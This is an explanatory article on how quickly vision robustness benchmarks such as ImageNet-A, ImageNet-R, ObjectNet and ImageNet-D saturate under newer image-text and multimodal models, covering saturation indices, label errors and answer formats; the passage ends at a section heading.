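# How quickly vision robustness benchmarks released since 2022 saturate under newer foundation models

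## What are these benchmarks, and why were they needed?

A vision robustness benchmark is a set of labelled test images chosen or made to differ from the photographs on which researchers usually train and score image classifiers. The images show ordinary objects, but an odd viewpoint, a misleading background, added noise, or the use of a drawing instead of a photograph makes them harder to recognise. A classifier that does well on everyday photographs but badly on these images has learned something narrower than how to recognise the objects, and anyone who wants to use it outside the laboratory needs to know that.

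Most of these collections derive from ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, many as narrow as a single breed of dog. Models are trained on nearly 1.3 million images and scored on another 50,000, called the validation set. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's top-ranked class matches the label.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between test images and training images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind that matters here, in which the probability of a given image, P(X), changes but the probability of a label given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a charcoal drawing of a cat is rare in ImageNet, but its correct label is still "cat".

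### The older test sets

Four datasets published between 2019 and 2021 became standard: ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the first three. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions (paintings, embroidery, toys) of 200 ImageNet classes. ObjectNet holds about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. It has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts, each at five strengths, to the ImageNet validation images.

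ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers selected because ResNet-50, a standard network of the ImageNet era, misclassified them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that images were kept only if ResNet-50 had less than 15% confidence in the correct class, and that human accuracy on them is roughly 90%.

Such a set is justified by its release gap, the difference at publication between a model's accuracy on a reference set such as ImageNet and its accuracy on the new images. These gaps were very large for networks trained only on ImageNet, before a different kind of model appeared.

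### Models that learn from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image-text model released in 2021, on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and different for mismatched ones. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for every class ("a photo of a snail") and picks the class whose caption best matches the image by this measure. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples for the task. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2, a later model of the same family, on a collection of 10 billion images.

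Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, ran ResNet-50 and a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, on the same test sets. Two years later Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, published zero-shot scores for their own image-text model and for the largest SigLIP 2. Together the two papers give a short history, in top-1 accuracy (%):

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | Scores from |
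| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 | 35.39 | 36.18 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 71.28 | 87.74 | 66.32 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 88.0 | Bolya and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder (G) | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 88.2 | Bolya and colleagues |

The models in the first two rows are level on ImageNet, but CLIP is ahead by 30 to 71 points on the shifted sets, so ImageNet scores alone would have shown no progress. ResNet-50's near-zero score on ImageNet-A is an artefact of how the images were selected, but the older AlexNet and VGG-16 also scored under 3%. By 2025 the best models did better on all three shifted sets than on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder differ by a tenth of a point on ImageNet-R, or about 30 images out of 30,000. That is close to saturation, the point at which the best models score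 near the maximum and can't be reliably told apart.

The benchmarks in the table differ in how many classes a model chooses from, and a shorter list makes the task easier. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200, and the ObjectNet column uses 113. (For the first two rows, the 113 is inferred from the chance level that Taesiri and colleagues report.) When Bolya and colleagues used all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder fell from 88.2% to 79.0% and SigLIP 2 from 88.0% to 78.1%, so the full ObjectNet has more room for improvement than the table suggests.

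Scores also depend on the evaluation protocol. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports 68.38% for CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, against 75.03% in the table above and 75.5% in the comparison by Tschannen and colleagues. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore come from prompts and image processing rather than the models.

A second common protocol is the linear probe, in which researchers freeze the model and train one simple classification layer on top of it, here with ImageNet's labels. Scores on the shifted sets are lower under this protocol. *DINOv3* (2025) lists Perception Encoder at 89.0% on ImageNet-A, 92.2% on ImageNet-R and 80.2% on ObjectNet. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.9%, 94.4% and 83.8% for a model trained on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts. Between the two papers, the ObjectNet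 score rose by 3.6 points, while the ImageNet-A score barely changed.

On ImageNet-C, the same probe comparison measures error, so lower is better. DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, scores best at 19.6, ahead of Perception Encoder at 22.7 and SigLIP 2 at 30.0. The spread is wider than on ImageNet-R, so the corruption set still separated strong models in 2025.

Multimodal language models, which take images as input and answer in text, are harder to compare with other vision models. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, gave several of them the full list of class names and asked for the right one. GPT-4o scored 77.20% on ImageNet, 84.38% on ImageNet-R and 62.46% on ImageNet-C, behind an open version of CLIP on all three (84.37%, 93.76% and 66.96%). Llama 3.2 scored 49.15% on ImageNet. These scores are a poor guide to what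 current systems can recognise, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and picking from a list of 1,000 names in a prompt is an awkward way to use them.

### Better generalisation, or familiar pictures?

Web-trained models may recognise objects in a more general way than earlier models did. Or their training data may already have included the kinds of pictures in the test sets, in which case a high score on ImageNet-R is no evidence of how well they would recognise objects in kinds of pictures that the web lacks.

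Li and colleagues argue that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are familiar to models trained on web images. Blur and JPEG artefacts were foreign to a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but they are common on the web. Searching LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions readily turned up examples. The team also compared the statistics of image features across whole datasets using FID, where a larger value means less alike. The FID from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new distortions that the team designed. Current models also do worse on the new distortions, and the team takes this as a sign that the distortions are less familiar. This argument is weaker, because an image can be hard simply because the distortion destroys information. The comparison did not include models retrained without the blurred images.

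Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for other kinds of shift in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was closer still, so the remaining data was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. Doing this for six test sets together removed about 12 million images. Training a small CLIP model on the remaining images lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 67.88% on ImageNet-R and from 50.21% to 44.12% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. Accuracy fell by about one point on ImageNet-A and did not fall on ObjectNet.

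Those losses are small. In one run, the team removed only the near-matches to ImageNet-Sketch, and the model still scored 44.78% on the drawings. The usual relation for ImageNet-trained networks predicts roughly 14%. The team concluded that close matches could not be the main explanation.

A year later, an overlapping group found that deleting near-matches of particular drawings had left many other drawings in place. At least 6.4% of the pruned collection still consisted of renditions. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and assembled 57 million LAION images that were almost all photographs. CLIP trained on these images averaged 17.81% on cleaned-up rendition test sets, compared with 39.58% when trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. On photographic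 test sets, the photographs-only model did slightly better, averaging 39.72% against 36.99%. The paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising across styles.

For renditions, this evidence seems decisive, at least at the scale of the experiment. The models were small, but the relative loss held steady from 4 million to 57 million training images, and there is no obvious reason for it to vanish with more. Much of the rise on ImageNet-R therefore reflects a change in the training data, and the benchmark no longer measures what it was built to measure.

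ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist of photographs, so removing drawings from the training data was unlikely to hurt performance on them. In the 2023 experiment, which does apply to these two sets, LAION was no closer to them than ImageNet's own training images are. Reducing LAION's similarity to ImageNet-A to the ImageNet level meant deleting fewer than 140,000 pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point out that nobody can say what "domain" the ImageNet-A photographs form, so it is impossible to remove that domain from a training set and test the effect.

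Scores within one model family also suggest that progress does not come only from exposure to the right pictures. Bolya and colleagues list the smallest and largest SigLIP 2 models with the same 10 billion training images. The small model scores 91.7% on ImageNet-R and the large one 96.6%, but on ImageNet-A they score 55.0% and 90.5%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the large model also takes higher-resolution images as input, and a bigger network may simply retain more of what it was trained on. Some gains also came without new pictures in Bolya and colleagues' own training runs, which held the data fixed at 2.3 billion image-caption pairs and changed only the recipe. Raising the final image resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on an average over ImageNet and five of its shifted variants. Stronger random cropping, colour changes and flips together added 2.4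 points on ObjectNet.

Better handling of framing may also explain part of the rise. In most ImageNet-A and ObjectNet images, the object is near the centre and is often small. Taesiri and colleagues found that enlarging each ImageNet-A image and cropping to the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. A newer model can therefore score higher on these sets without getting better at recognising strange shapes or poses. However, the same crop did not help CLIP, so framing explains some of the old failures but probably little of the difference between recent models.

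Although scores on the old sets were near-perfect, image-text models still had weaknesses that those sets no longer exposed but other images did. Jia and colleagues used a search procedure to find text prompts that make an image generator produce misleading pictures of ten common animals, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. CLIP classified 38.25% of the pictures correctly, with only ten answers to choose from. Mishra and colleagues reported that gains on academic benchmarks often failed to carry over to Meta's internal tasks, such as matching Instagram videos to advertisements, where their model beat a Perception Encoder of similar size by about 11 points. Their model had trained on Instagram and Facebook posts, so its lead may come from familiarity with the data.

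### Three kinds of successor

Researchers responded with new test sets of three broad kinds.

ImageNet-D, released in March 2024, uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text prompts by removing noise step by step. Its images show everyday objects with backgrounds, textures and materials that photographers rarely capture. The benchmark was an attempt to restore variety and difficulty without having to find such scenes on the web.

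For ImageNet-Hard (2023), Taesiri and colleagues combined existing images from earlier ImageNet-type sets that CLIP still got wrong after many attempts at zooming in and out. They wanted to restore room for models to improve, using failures that better framing could not fix.

Controlled-factor sets vary one property, such as background, size, lighting or distortion strength, and hold the rest fixed. PUG, released in August 2023, renders its scenes in a video-game engine, so researchers can trace an error to its cause, which a collection of difficult photographs does not allow. LAION-C followed in June 2025 with six artificial distortions, including mosaics built from other pictures and bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues chose effects so contrived that even a web-scale training set should hardly contain them, because ImageNet-C's distortions were no longer unfamiliar.

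## How can you tell that a benchmark is saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. A high score alone is not enough, because a benchmark on which the best model scores 95% and the runner-up 90% still ranks them. If the top models are indistinguishable but well short of the ceiling, as when the best five all score 60%, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

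A stagnant benchmark can become informative again if a new kind of model, such as one that reasons step by step or uses tools, scores well above the others. Something similar happened with ImageNet-A, which was of little use for comparing networks before CLIP. A saturated benchmark can't recover this way because a better model has almost nothing left to get right. Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as a defect, because if the labels are sound and the test measures what it should, it means that models have learned the task.

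Akhtar and colleagues reject other researchers' criterion that a benchmark is saturated once models match human accuracy, partly because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and partly because models can still differ above the human level. On ImageNet-A, for example, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder had both passed the human level of roughly 90% by 2025. The 2.1 points between them are about 4.6 standard errors, far more than luck would produce, so the benchmark could still rank them. On ImageNet-R they differ by only about 0.7 standard errors, too little to rank them.

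### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express "indistinguishable" as a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it from the test set size, n, and the scores of the best and k-th best models, s₁ and sₖ, written as fractions. They set k = 5 because most of the benchmarks they studied have scores for about five to seven recent models.

1. Shrink the test set to an effective size, n_eff = n^0.5. A set of 10,000 questions then counts as 100.
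2. Work out the standard error of the difference between the two scores: SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + sₖ(1 − sₖ)/n_eff ]. This is the usual formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, applied to both models.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error: R = (s₁ − sₖ)/SE.
4. Convert the result to an index: S = exp(−R²). A tie gives 1. A difference of one standard error gives 0.37, and a difference of two gives 0.02.

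The team sorts the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92, which puts it in the top bin. The best five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on it, the standard error is 3.4 points, and R is 0.30.

The formula leaves out the condition about the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score that any model has achieved as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. As a result, LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions for language models, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only about 79%. They call this stagnation, but they had to look at the scores to identify it. A high index shows that the top models have similar scores, but not whether higher scores are still possible.

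Shrinking the test set is the most debatable step. The team's benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would get indices near zero for trivial differences. But shrinking n discards much of the precision that a large test set provides. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and its top five models span 11.4 points. The index counts the questions as 50, so R is only 1.23. The team's 95% test treats any difference below 1.96 standard errors as indistinguishable, so it can't separate the first and fifth models, yet the paper describes the exam as having strong discriminative power. With all 2,500 questions R would be about 8.7, which fits that description much better. The ordinary standard error is a better way to decide whether two particular models differ.

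The team also checked how much its choices matter:

| Change of setting | Rank correlation of the indices | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 3 instead of 5 | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| n_eff = 1 instead of n^0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| n_eff = n instead of n^0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues emphasise the correlations, which show that the benchmarks' order is fairly stable, and add that most moves are between neighbouring bins. Even so, over half of the benchmarks change bin under each alternative. The index is good for ranking a collection of benchmarks, but a label such as "moderate" on a single benchmark means little without the index's settings.

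All 60 benchmarks in the study are text-only because the team deliberately excluded multimodal ones. The study mentions ImageNet only in passing, as an example of near-ceiling performance. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have a high or very high index. That proportion may not hold for image benchmarks, but the arithmetic works for any accuracy score on a fixed test set.

### Four models on ImageNet-D

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, tested four multimodal language models on their 4,835 diffusion-generated images. MiniGPT-4 scored 71.96%, LLaVA-1.5 71.95%, LLaVA-NeXT 64.76% and the original LLaVA 49.65%. The effective size is √4,835, or about 69.5. With only four scores the default k = 5 is impossible, but smaller values are easy to try:

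| k | k-th model | Difference from the best (points) | Standard error (points) | R | Index | Bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.01 | 7.6 | 0.001 | 1.00 | very high |
| 3 | LLaVA-NeXT | 7.20 | 7.9 | 0.92 | 0.43 | moderate |
| 4 | LLaVA | 22.31 | 8.1 | 2.77 | 0.0005 | very low |

Adding two more models to the comparison moves the same benchmark, on the day of its release, from the top bin to the bottom one. The index depends only on the two scores at the ends of the range, so a single weak or outdated model in k-th place can push it to zero. The fifth-best model on a crowded leaderboard is usually recent and strong, but vision benchmarks often have only a handful of published scores, so the k-th model may be whatever the researchers had available.

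The effective size matters just as much. At k = 3, an effective size of 4,835, which counts every image, cuts the standard error to 0.94 points and raises R to 7.6, so the index is practically zero. An effective size of 1 gives an index of 0.99. The index can therefore fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1 for the same three scores on the same images.

With data this sparse, looking at the scores directly is safer. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 are tied, both are clearly ahead of LLaVA-NeXT, and none is near 100%, so the scores show neither saturation nor stagnation. The best CLIP model scored 21.96% in the paper's main comparison, but using it to fill the fifth place would add a score that is not directly comparable, because CLIP had to pick from a whole list of classes while the multimodal models chose between two.

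### How much room is left?

A second measure deals with the distance to the ceiling. The share of headroom closed compares the progress since release with the progress that was possible:

share of headroom closed = (later score − release score) / (ceiling − release score)

Unlike the saturation index, the share of headroom closed needs only one good later score. However, it depends on an assumed ceiling, and small changes in that ceiling can change the result a lot. Suppose a new model scored 85% on the ImageNet-D questions where the best multimodal model at release scored 71.96%. If the ceiling is 100%, the new model has closed 47% of the headroom.

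A perfect score may be out of reach, though, because some images may be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers check the images and found 91.09% agreement. If that figure is the ceiling, the share rises to 68%. But there are only two options, so a perfect recogniser would still be right about half the time on ambiguous images. If the remaining 8.91% of images were all ambiguous, the ceiling would be about 95.5% and the share 55%. Agreement is only a rough guide to the ceiling, since a careless worker can disagree about a clear image.

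Human accuracy is no better as a ceiling, because models can exceed it. On ImageNet-A, Perception Encoder scores 92.6%, while humans score 90%. If the human score were the ceiling, the improvement from ResNet-50's 0.21% to Perception Encoder's score would close 103% of the headroom.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation, for text, of why a ceiling might lie below 100%. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. When the input leaves out something that the answer depends on, no model can make up for it, however large. Some of the missing information could be supplied, for instance by a clearer question. The rest has no definite value, because the "correct" answer depends on taste or judgement.

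Majumdar then applied the saturation index, with k = 5, to four types of benchmark. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had a high index, though most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign that the models have reached a ceiling set by the task. Stagnation could equally explain it, since scores bunched below 100% look the same whether the limit comes from the task or from the current generation of models. Distinguishing the two requires independent evidence about the answers.

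For images, such evidence comes from relabelling. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, marking every ImageNet class that was present. About 38% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and about 4% showed none. The original label was among the correct ones for 86% of the images. A perfect recogniser could therefore score about 86% on the original labels, plus a few chance matches, or less if it sometimes named a different object in the same image.

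EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, nevertheless scored 90.13% on the original labels, probably in part because it had learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. On images where the annotators found a single correct class that differed from the original label, EVA-02 got 26.8% right, the second-lowest score of the 13 models, although it was the best model overall. GPT-4o got 38.3%. Errors in the new labels may account for the rest. When the annotators rechecked these images, they decided that their own first label had been completely wrong in about half of them.

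The new labels also narrowed the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7, because GPT-4o rose from 76.40% to 82.36% while EVA-02 stayed at 90%. The new scoring is more lenient, since it counts any correct label and accepts every answer for images without a valid class, but it applied to all models alike. Poor labels had understated GPT-4o's ability and made ImageNet look further from saturation for multimodal models than it was.

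### Why do answer formats matter?

Image-text models choose from a list of class names, but a multimodal language model may get two options, four, 26, the full list, or none. On ImageNet-D, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9% and MiniGPT-4 scored 71.96%. Plotted on one line, the scores would show a jump of 50 points, but much of that comes from MiniGPT-4 getting an easier question.

Guessing accounts for some of the difference. If a question has m options, a model that picks blindly is right 1/m of the time. The standard correction is

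corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The correction for guessing estimates the share of answers a model knows by assuming that it guesses evenly among the options on the rest. With two options, MiniGPT-4's 71.96% becomes 43.9%, LLaVA-NeXT's 64.76% becomes 29.5%, and LLaVA's 49.65% becomes −0.7%, which is no better than chance. CLIP chooses from a long list, where a random guess is almost never right, so its score hardly changes and the gap between it and MiniGPT-4 shrinks from 50 points to about 22.

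The assumption of even guessing is doubtful here because Zhang and colleagues paired the true class with the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. A model that makes the same mistakes as CLIP will confidently choose the wrong option, so the formula will understate how many images the model recognises. Within a single format, the correction does not change the share of headroom closed, provided the ceiling is corrected too. It matters for judging a score in absolute terms or comparing it with a score from another format.

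Correcting for guesses doesn't make the formats equivalent, because it ignores how plausible the wrong options are. This has affected a dispute over whether multimodal models can classify images. *Why Are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Yuhui Zhang, Unell et al., 2024) found that models such as LLaVA-1.5 fell far behind CLIP on ImageNet and other standard datasets. Liu, Xiao and colleagues challenged that view later that year in *Revisiting MLLMs*. They tested ten multimodal models on ten datasets, with 26 options per question and the wrong ones drawn at random. The image-text models chose from the same options.

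| Model | Type | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Bird species (CUB200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | multimodal | 76.3 | 58.1 | 23.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | multimodal | 94.0 | 88.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | multimodal | 97.4 | 86.9 | 79.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L | image-text | 96.3 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| SigLIP | image-text | 97.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 |

The newer multimodal models had caught up on everyday objects, and two of them were ahead of SigLIP on ObjectNet, but they were still well behind on bird species. Liu and colleagues traced much of the improvement to better language models. When they replaced LLaVA-1.5's language model, Vicuna, with Qwen2 but kept its training procedure and CLIP image encoder, average accuracy on the four general datasets rose from 75.3% to 86.0%. Replacing only the image encoder raised it to 78.8%. Qwen2 also named ImageNet objects from written descriptions more accurately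 than Vicuna (90.7% versus 70.7%). A later model can therefore score higher on an image benchmark mainly because its language model contains more information about what the class names mean.

Liu and colleagues knew that the number of options would affect the scores. Qwen2-VL scored 99.5% on ImageNet with four options, 99.1% with eight, 98.3% with 16 and 97.4% with 26. Guessing explains little of this decline, since scores corrected for guessing fall by almost as much, from 99.3% to 97.3%. A longer list is more likely to include a class that resembles the right one. When they replaced the random options with the 25 class names most similar to the right one, according to the text model BERT, Qwen2-VL lost another 2.3 points and SigLIP lost 1.5, which they called a slight decrease.

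Kisel and colleagues found larger effects. They gave four multimodal models the same 625 ImageNet images, one per class, and changed only what the models could choose from. In one version the three wrong options were random. In another they had names similar to the right one, again according to BERT. In a harder version they were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. Finally, the models had to pick from all 1,000 class names. The table gives accuracy on the original labels (%), and the last column applies the saturation index to the four scores in each row, with k = 4:

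| Wrong options | GPT-4o | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | Saturation index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 random | 99.62 | 99.64 | 99.34 | 99.28 | 0.97 |
| 3 with similar names | 95.86 | 92.68 | 93.13 | 88.59 | 0.39 |
| 3 that EVA-02 confuses | 90.66 | 83.72 | 85.80 | 79.93 | 0.31 |
| All 999 others | 74.69 | 63.68 | 64.16 | 42.56 | 0.003 |

With random options, the benchmark looks saturated because the models all score close to 100% and within 0.4 points of one another. With the full list, they are 32 points apart on the same images. Saturation therefore depends on both the images and the question, and harder wrong options can make a saturated set of images useful again. Correcting for guessing doesn't remove the differences between the rows. GPT-4o's corrected scores, from top to bottom, are 99.5%, 94.5%, 87.5% and 74.7%.

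The two papers' results with similar names are hard to reconcile. A test with 25 similar names should be harder than one with three, yet Qwen2-VL scored 95.1% with 25, and the newer Qwen3-VL scored 93.13% with three. The papers used different images, and differences in class names or prompts could also contribute to the discrepancy. Kisel and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment was a single run without confidence intervals, but chance variation should be small on 50,000 images.

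Much of the multimodal models' apparent gain also disappears when they are tested with the full list. On all 31,250 images with the original labels, Qwen3-VL's best result without multiple choice was 68.74%, compared with 82.40% for SigLIP. With the new labels, the scores were 76.68% and 86.45%. Easy options had made the models seem about equally accurate, and the gap that remained without them was exaggerated by poor labels. These multimodal models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform.

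Even with the full list, a multimodal model can lose points for reasons other than poor recognition, such as giving a name that isn't on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of the images, GPT-4o for 5.3% and InternVL3.5 for 0.9%. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder, which turns names into numerical vectors, to find the class name closest in meaning to the model's answer. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 43.40% to 52.66% and GPT-4o's from 75.40% to 76.40%.

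The same method can also score free answers, where the model sees no list. LLaVA-OneVision's score rose substantially to 62.00% this way, while GPT-4o's fell to 70.92%. Qwen3-VL's free-answer score ranged from 57.65% to 68.74%, depending on the text encoder and the wording of the class names.

Scores also depend on how many images are in each request and whether they share a class. GPT-4o scored 86.03% when all the images in a request came from the same class, compared with 75.78% when the classes were mixed. The models tended to give every image in a same-class request the same label. LLaVA-OneVision dropped from 42.56% to 27.20% when it received ten images at a time instead of one. These effects are as large as the differences between successive models, so a later score is comparable with a release score only if the options, the scoring of stray answers and the batching are all the same.

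## How much of the gap on diffusion-generated images has closed?

On ImageNet-D, published in March 2024, the best image-text model with a usable later score has closed more than half of the gap that CLIP left. That model was already available when the benchmark came out, so the gain can't be attributed to later progress. For multimodal language models, it is unclear how much of the gap has closed, because the release paper and the main later study gave them different answer options.

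### The making of ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues took the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share and paired each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, a collection of labelled visual concepts. They turned each of the 61,811 pairs into a short prompt, such as "A backpack in the wheat field" or "A knitted backpack", and used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, to produce the pictures. Each picture's label was the class named in its prompt.

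CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 94% of the generated images correctly, so the team kept only those that four surrogate models all misclassified. Three were versions of CLIP: ViT-L/14, the same network with a higher input resolution (ViT-L/14-336), and a version built on ResNet-50. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Among the surviving images, CLIP mistook a plunger on a badminton court for a tennis racket and a bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks.

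Graduate students checked the images first, then ten crowd workers judged each one. The workers saw the intended class and answered yes or no to whether they could recognise that object in the picture and whether the thing in the picture could be used as one. To screen out careless workers, the team mixed in an obvious example of the class, an obvious non-example and some repeated images. In total, 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement on a sample of the benchmark.

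That percentage doesn't measure human accuracy, because the workers knew the intended answer and only had to confirm it. Under the second question, an object also qualified if it could merely be used as a chair or a ladle. A model might reasonably give such an object a different name, so some of the remaining errors on ImageNet-D may be defensible.

The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. Because 78% of the images vary the background, the overall score mostly measures how well a model handles unusual backgrounds.

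### The gap at release

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows top-1 accuracy (%) for eight of them, and the last column gives the release gap in percentage points. The first three models chose from a full list of class names, and the other five chose from two options.

| Model | ImageNet | Backgrounds | Textures | Materials | All of ImageNet-D | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
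| ResNet-152 | 69.18 | 13.79 | 13.86 | 18.85 | 14.40 | 54.78 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | 7.68 | 14.06 | 15.53 | 9.27 | 59.40 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.90 | 46.05 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 | 29.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Hermes-Yi-34B) | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 | 21.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 | 17.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 | 16.81 |
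| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna 13B) | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 | 13.93 |

The last row, from the paper's supplement, has the highest score at release. The paper's main comparison includes LLaVA-NeXT only with the Hermes language model, which scored 8 points lower. The top three models are within a point of one another, or about one standard error, so ImageNet-D could not rank them.

The benchmark also could not be used to rank the CLIP models. The three that had not served as surrogates scored between 21.61% and 21.96%, although their ObjectNet scores spanned 12 points. One likely reason is that the benchmark included only images that three other CLIP models misclassified, and related models probably share many of the same mistakes.

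The multimodal models' smaller gaps are largely due to the two-option format, in which guessing scores 50%. LLaVA scored at chance overall, so its gap of about 30 points is its entire margin above chance on ImageNet. It was slightly above chance on backgrounds but well below it on textures (40.53%) and materials (36.28%), by about four and six standard errors respectively, which guessing alone would not produce. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, and the wrong options came from CLIP's own mistakes, so LLaVA probably tended to choose them.

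Older methods of making classifiers robust did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues tried four that alter the training images, for example by changing their style or adding noise. All four reduced a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C, and the best, DeepAugment, cut the error measure from 81.74 to 70.31. On ImageNet-D, however, DeepAugment lowered the network's accuracy from 10.22% to 9.37%, and none of the other three methods beat the baseline. The test was harsh because a ResNet-50 had been used to help select the images.

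Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, two newer architectures, did better than a standard vision transformer on backgrounds but slightly worse on textures and materials. Pretraining ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet, improved its results on all three, with the largest gain on backgrounds. On older test sets, broader training data also helped more than new architectures.

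### Who chose the wrong answers?

In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) revisited ImageNet-D with four options per image. The options were the correct class and the three wrong classes that a "category selection" model rated most likely for that image. They repeated the test with ResNet-50, SigLIP-SO-14 (a large version of SigLIP) and CLIP ViT-L/14-336 as the selection model.

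They tested the two image-text models on their own and as image encoders in six LLaVA models, each pairing one encoder with one of three language models. The table gives accuracy (%) on the material images. Each column heading names the model that chose the incorrect answer options to include.

| Model tested | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14-336 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 92 | 24 | 14 |
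| SigLIP-SO-14 | 96 | 61 | 67 |
| LLaVA (CLIP encoder, Vicuna) | 89 | 48 | 45 |
| LLaVA (SigLIP encoder, Vicuna) | 90 | 48 | 52 |

CLIP scores 92% on 573 ImageNet-D images when the alternative labels are the wrong answers ResNet-50 ranks highest, but 14% on the same images when a different model picks them. SigLIP's 96% with ResNet-50's alternatives therefore doesn't show that ImageNet-D is saturated, even though CLIP scored only 22% at release. Those alternatives are easy to rule out even for CLIP, which failed on every one of these images when it helped to filter them.

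The very low scores, 13% to 14% across the three groups of images, all come from testing CLIP ViT-L/14-336 with wrong options selected using that same model. SigLIP never scores below 61%. The paper's discussion contradicts its table when it reports a large improvement by LLaVA on a list that was "difficult for SigLIP-SO-14". In the table, CLIP is the encoder that scored poorly on that list.

### A full-list score for SigLIP

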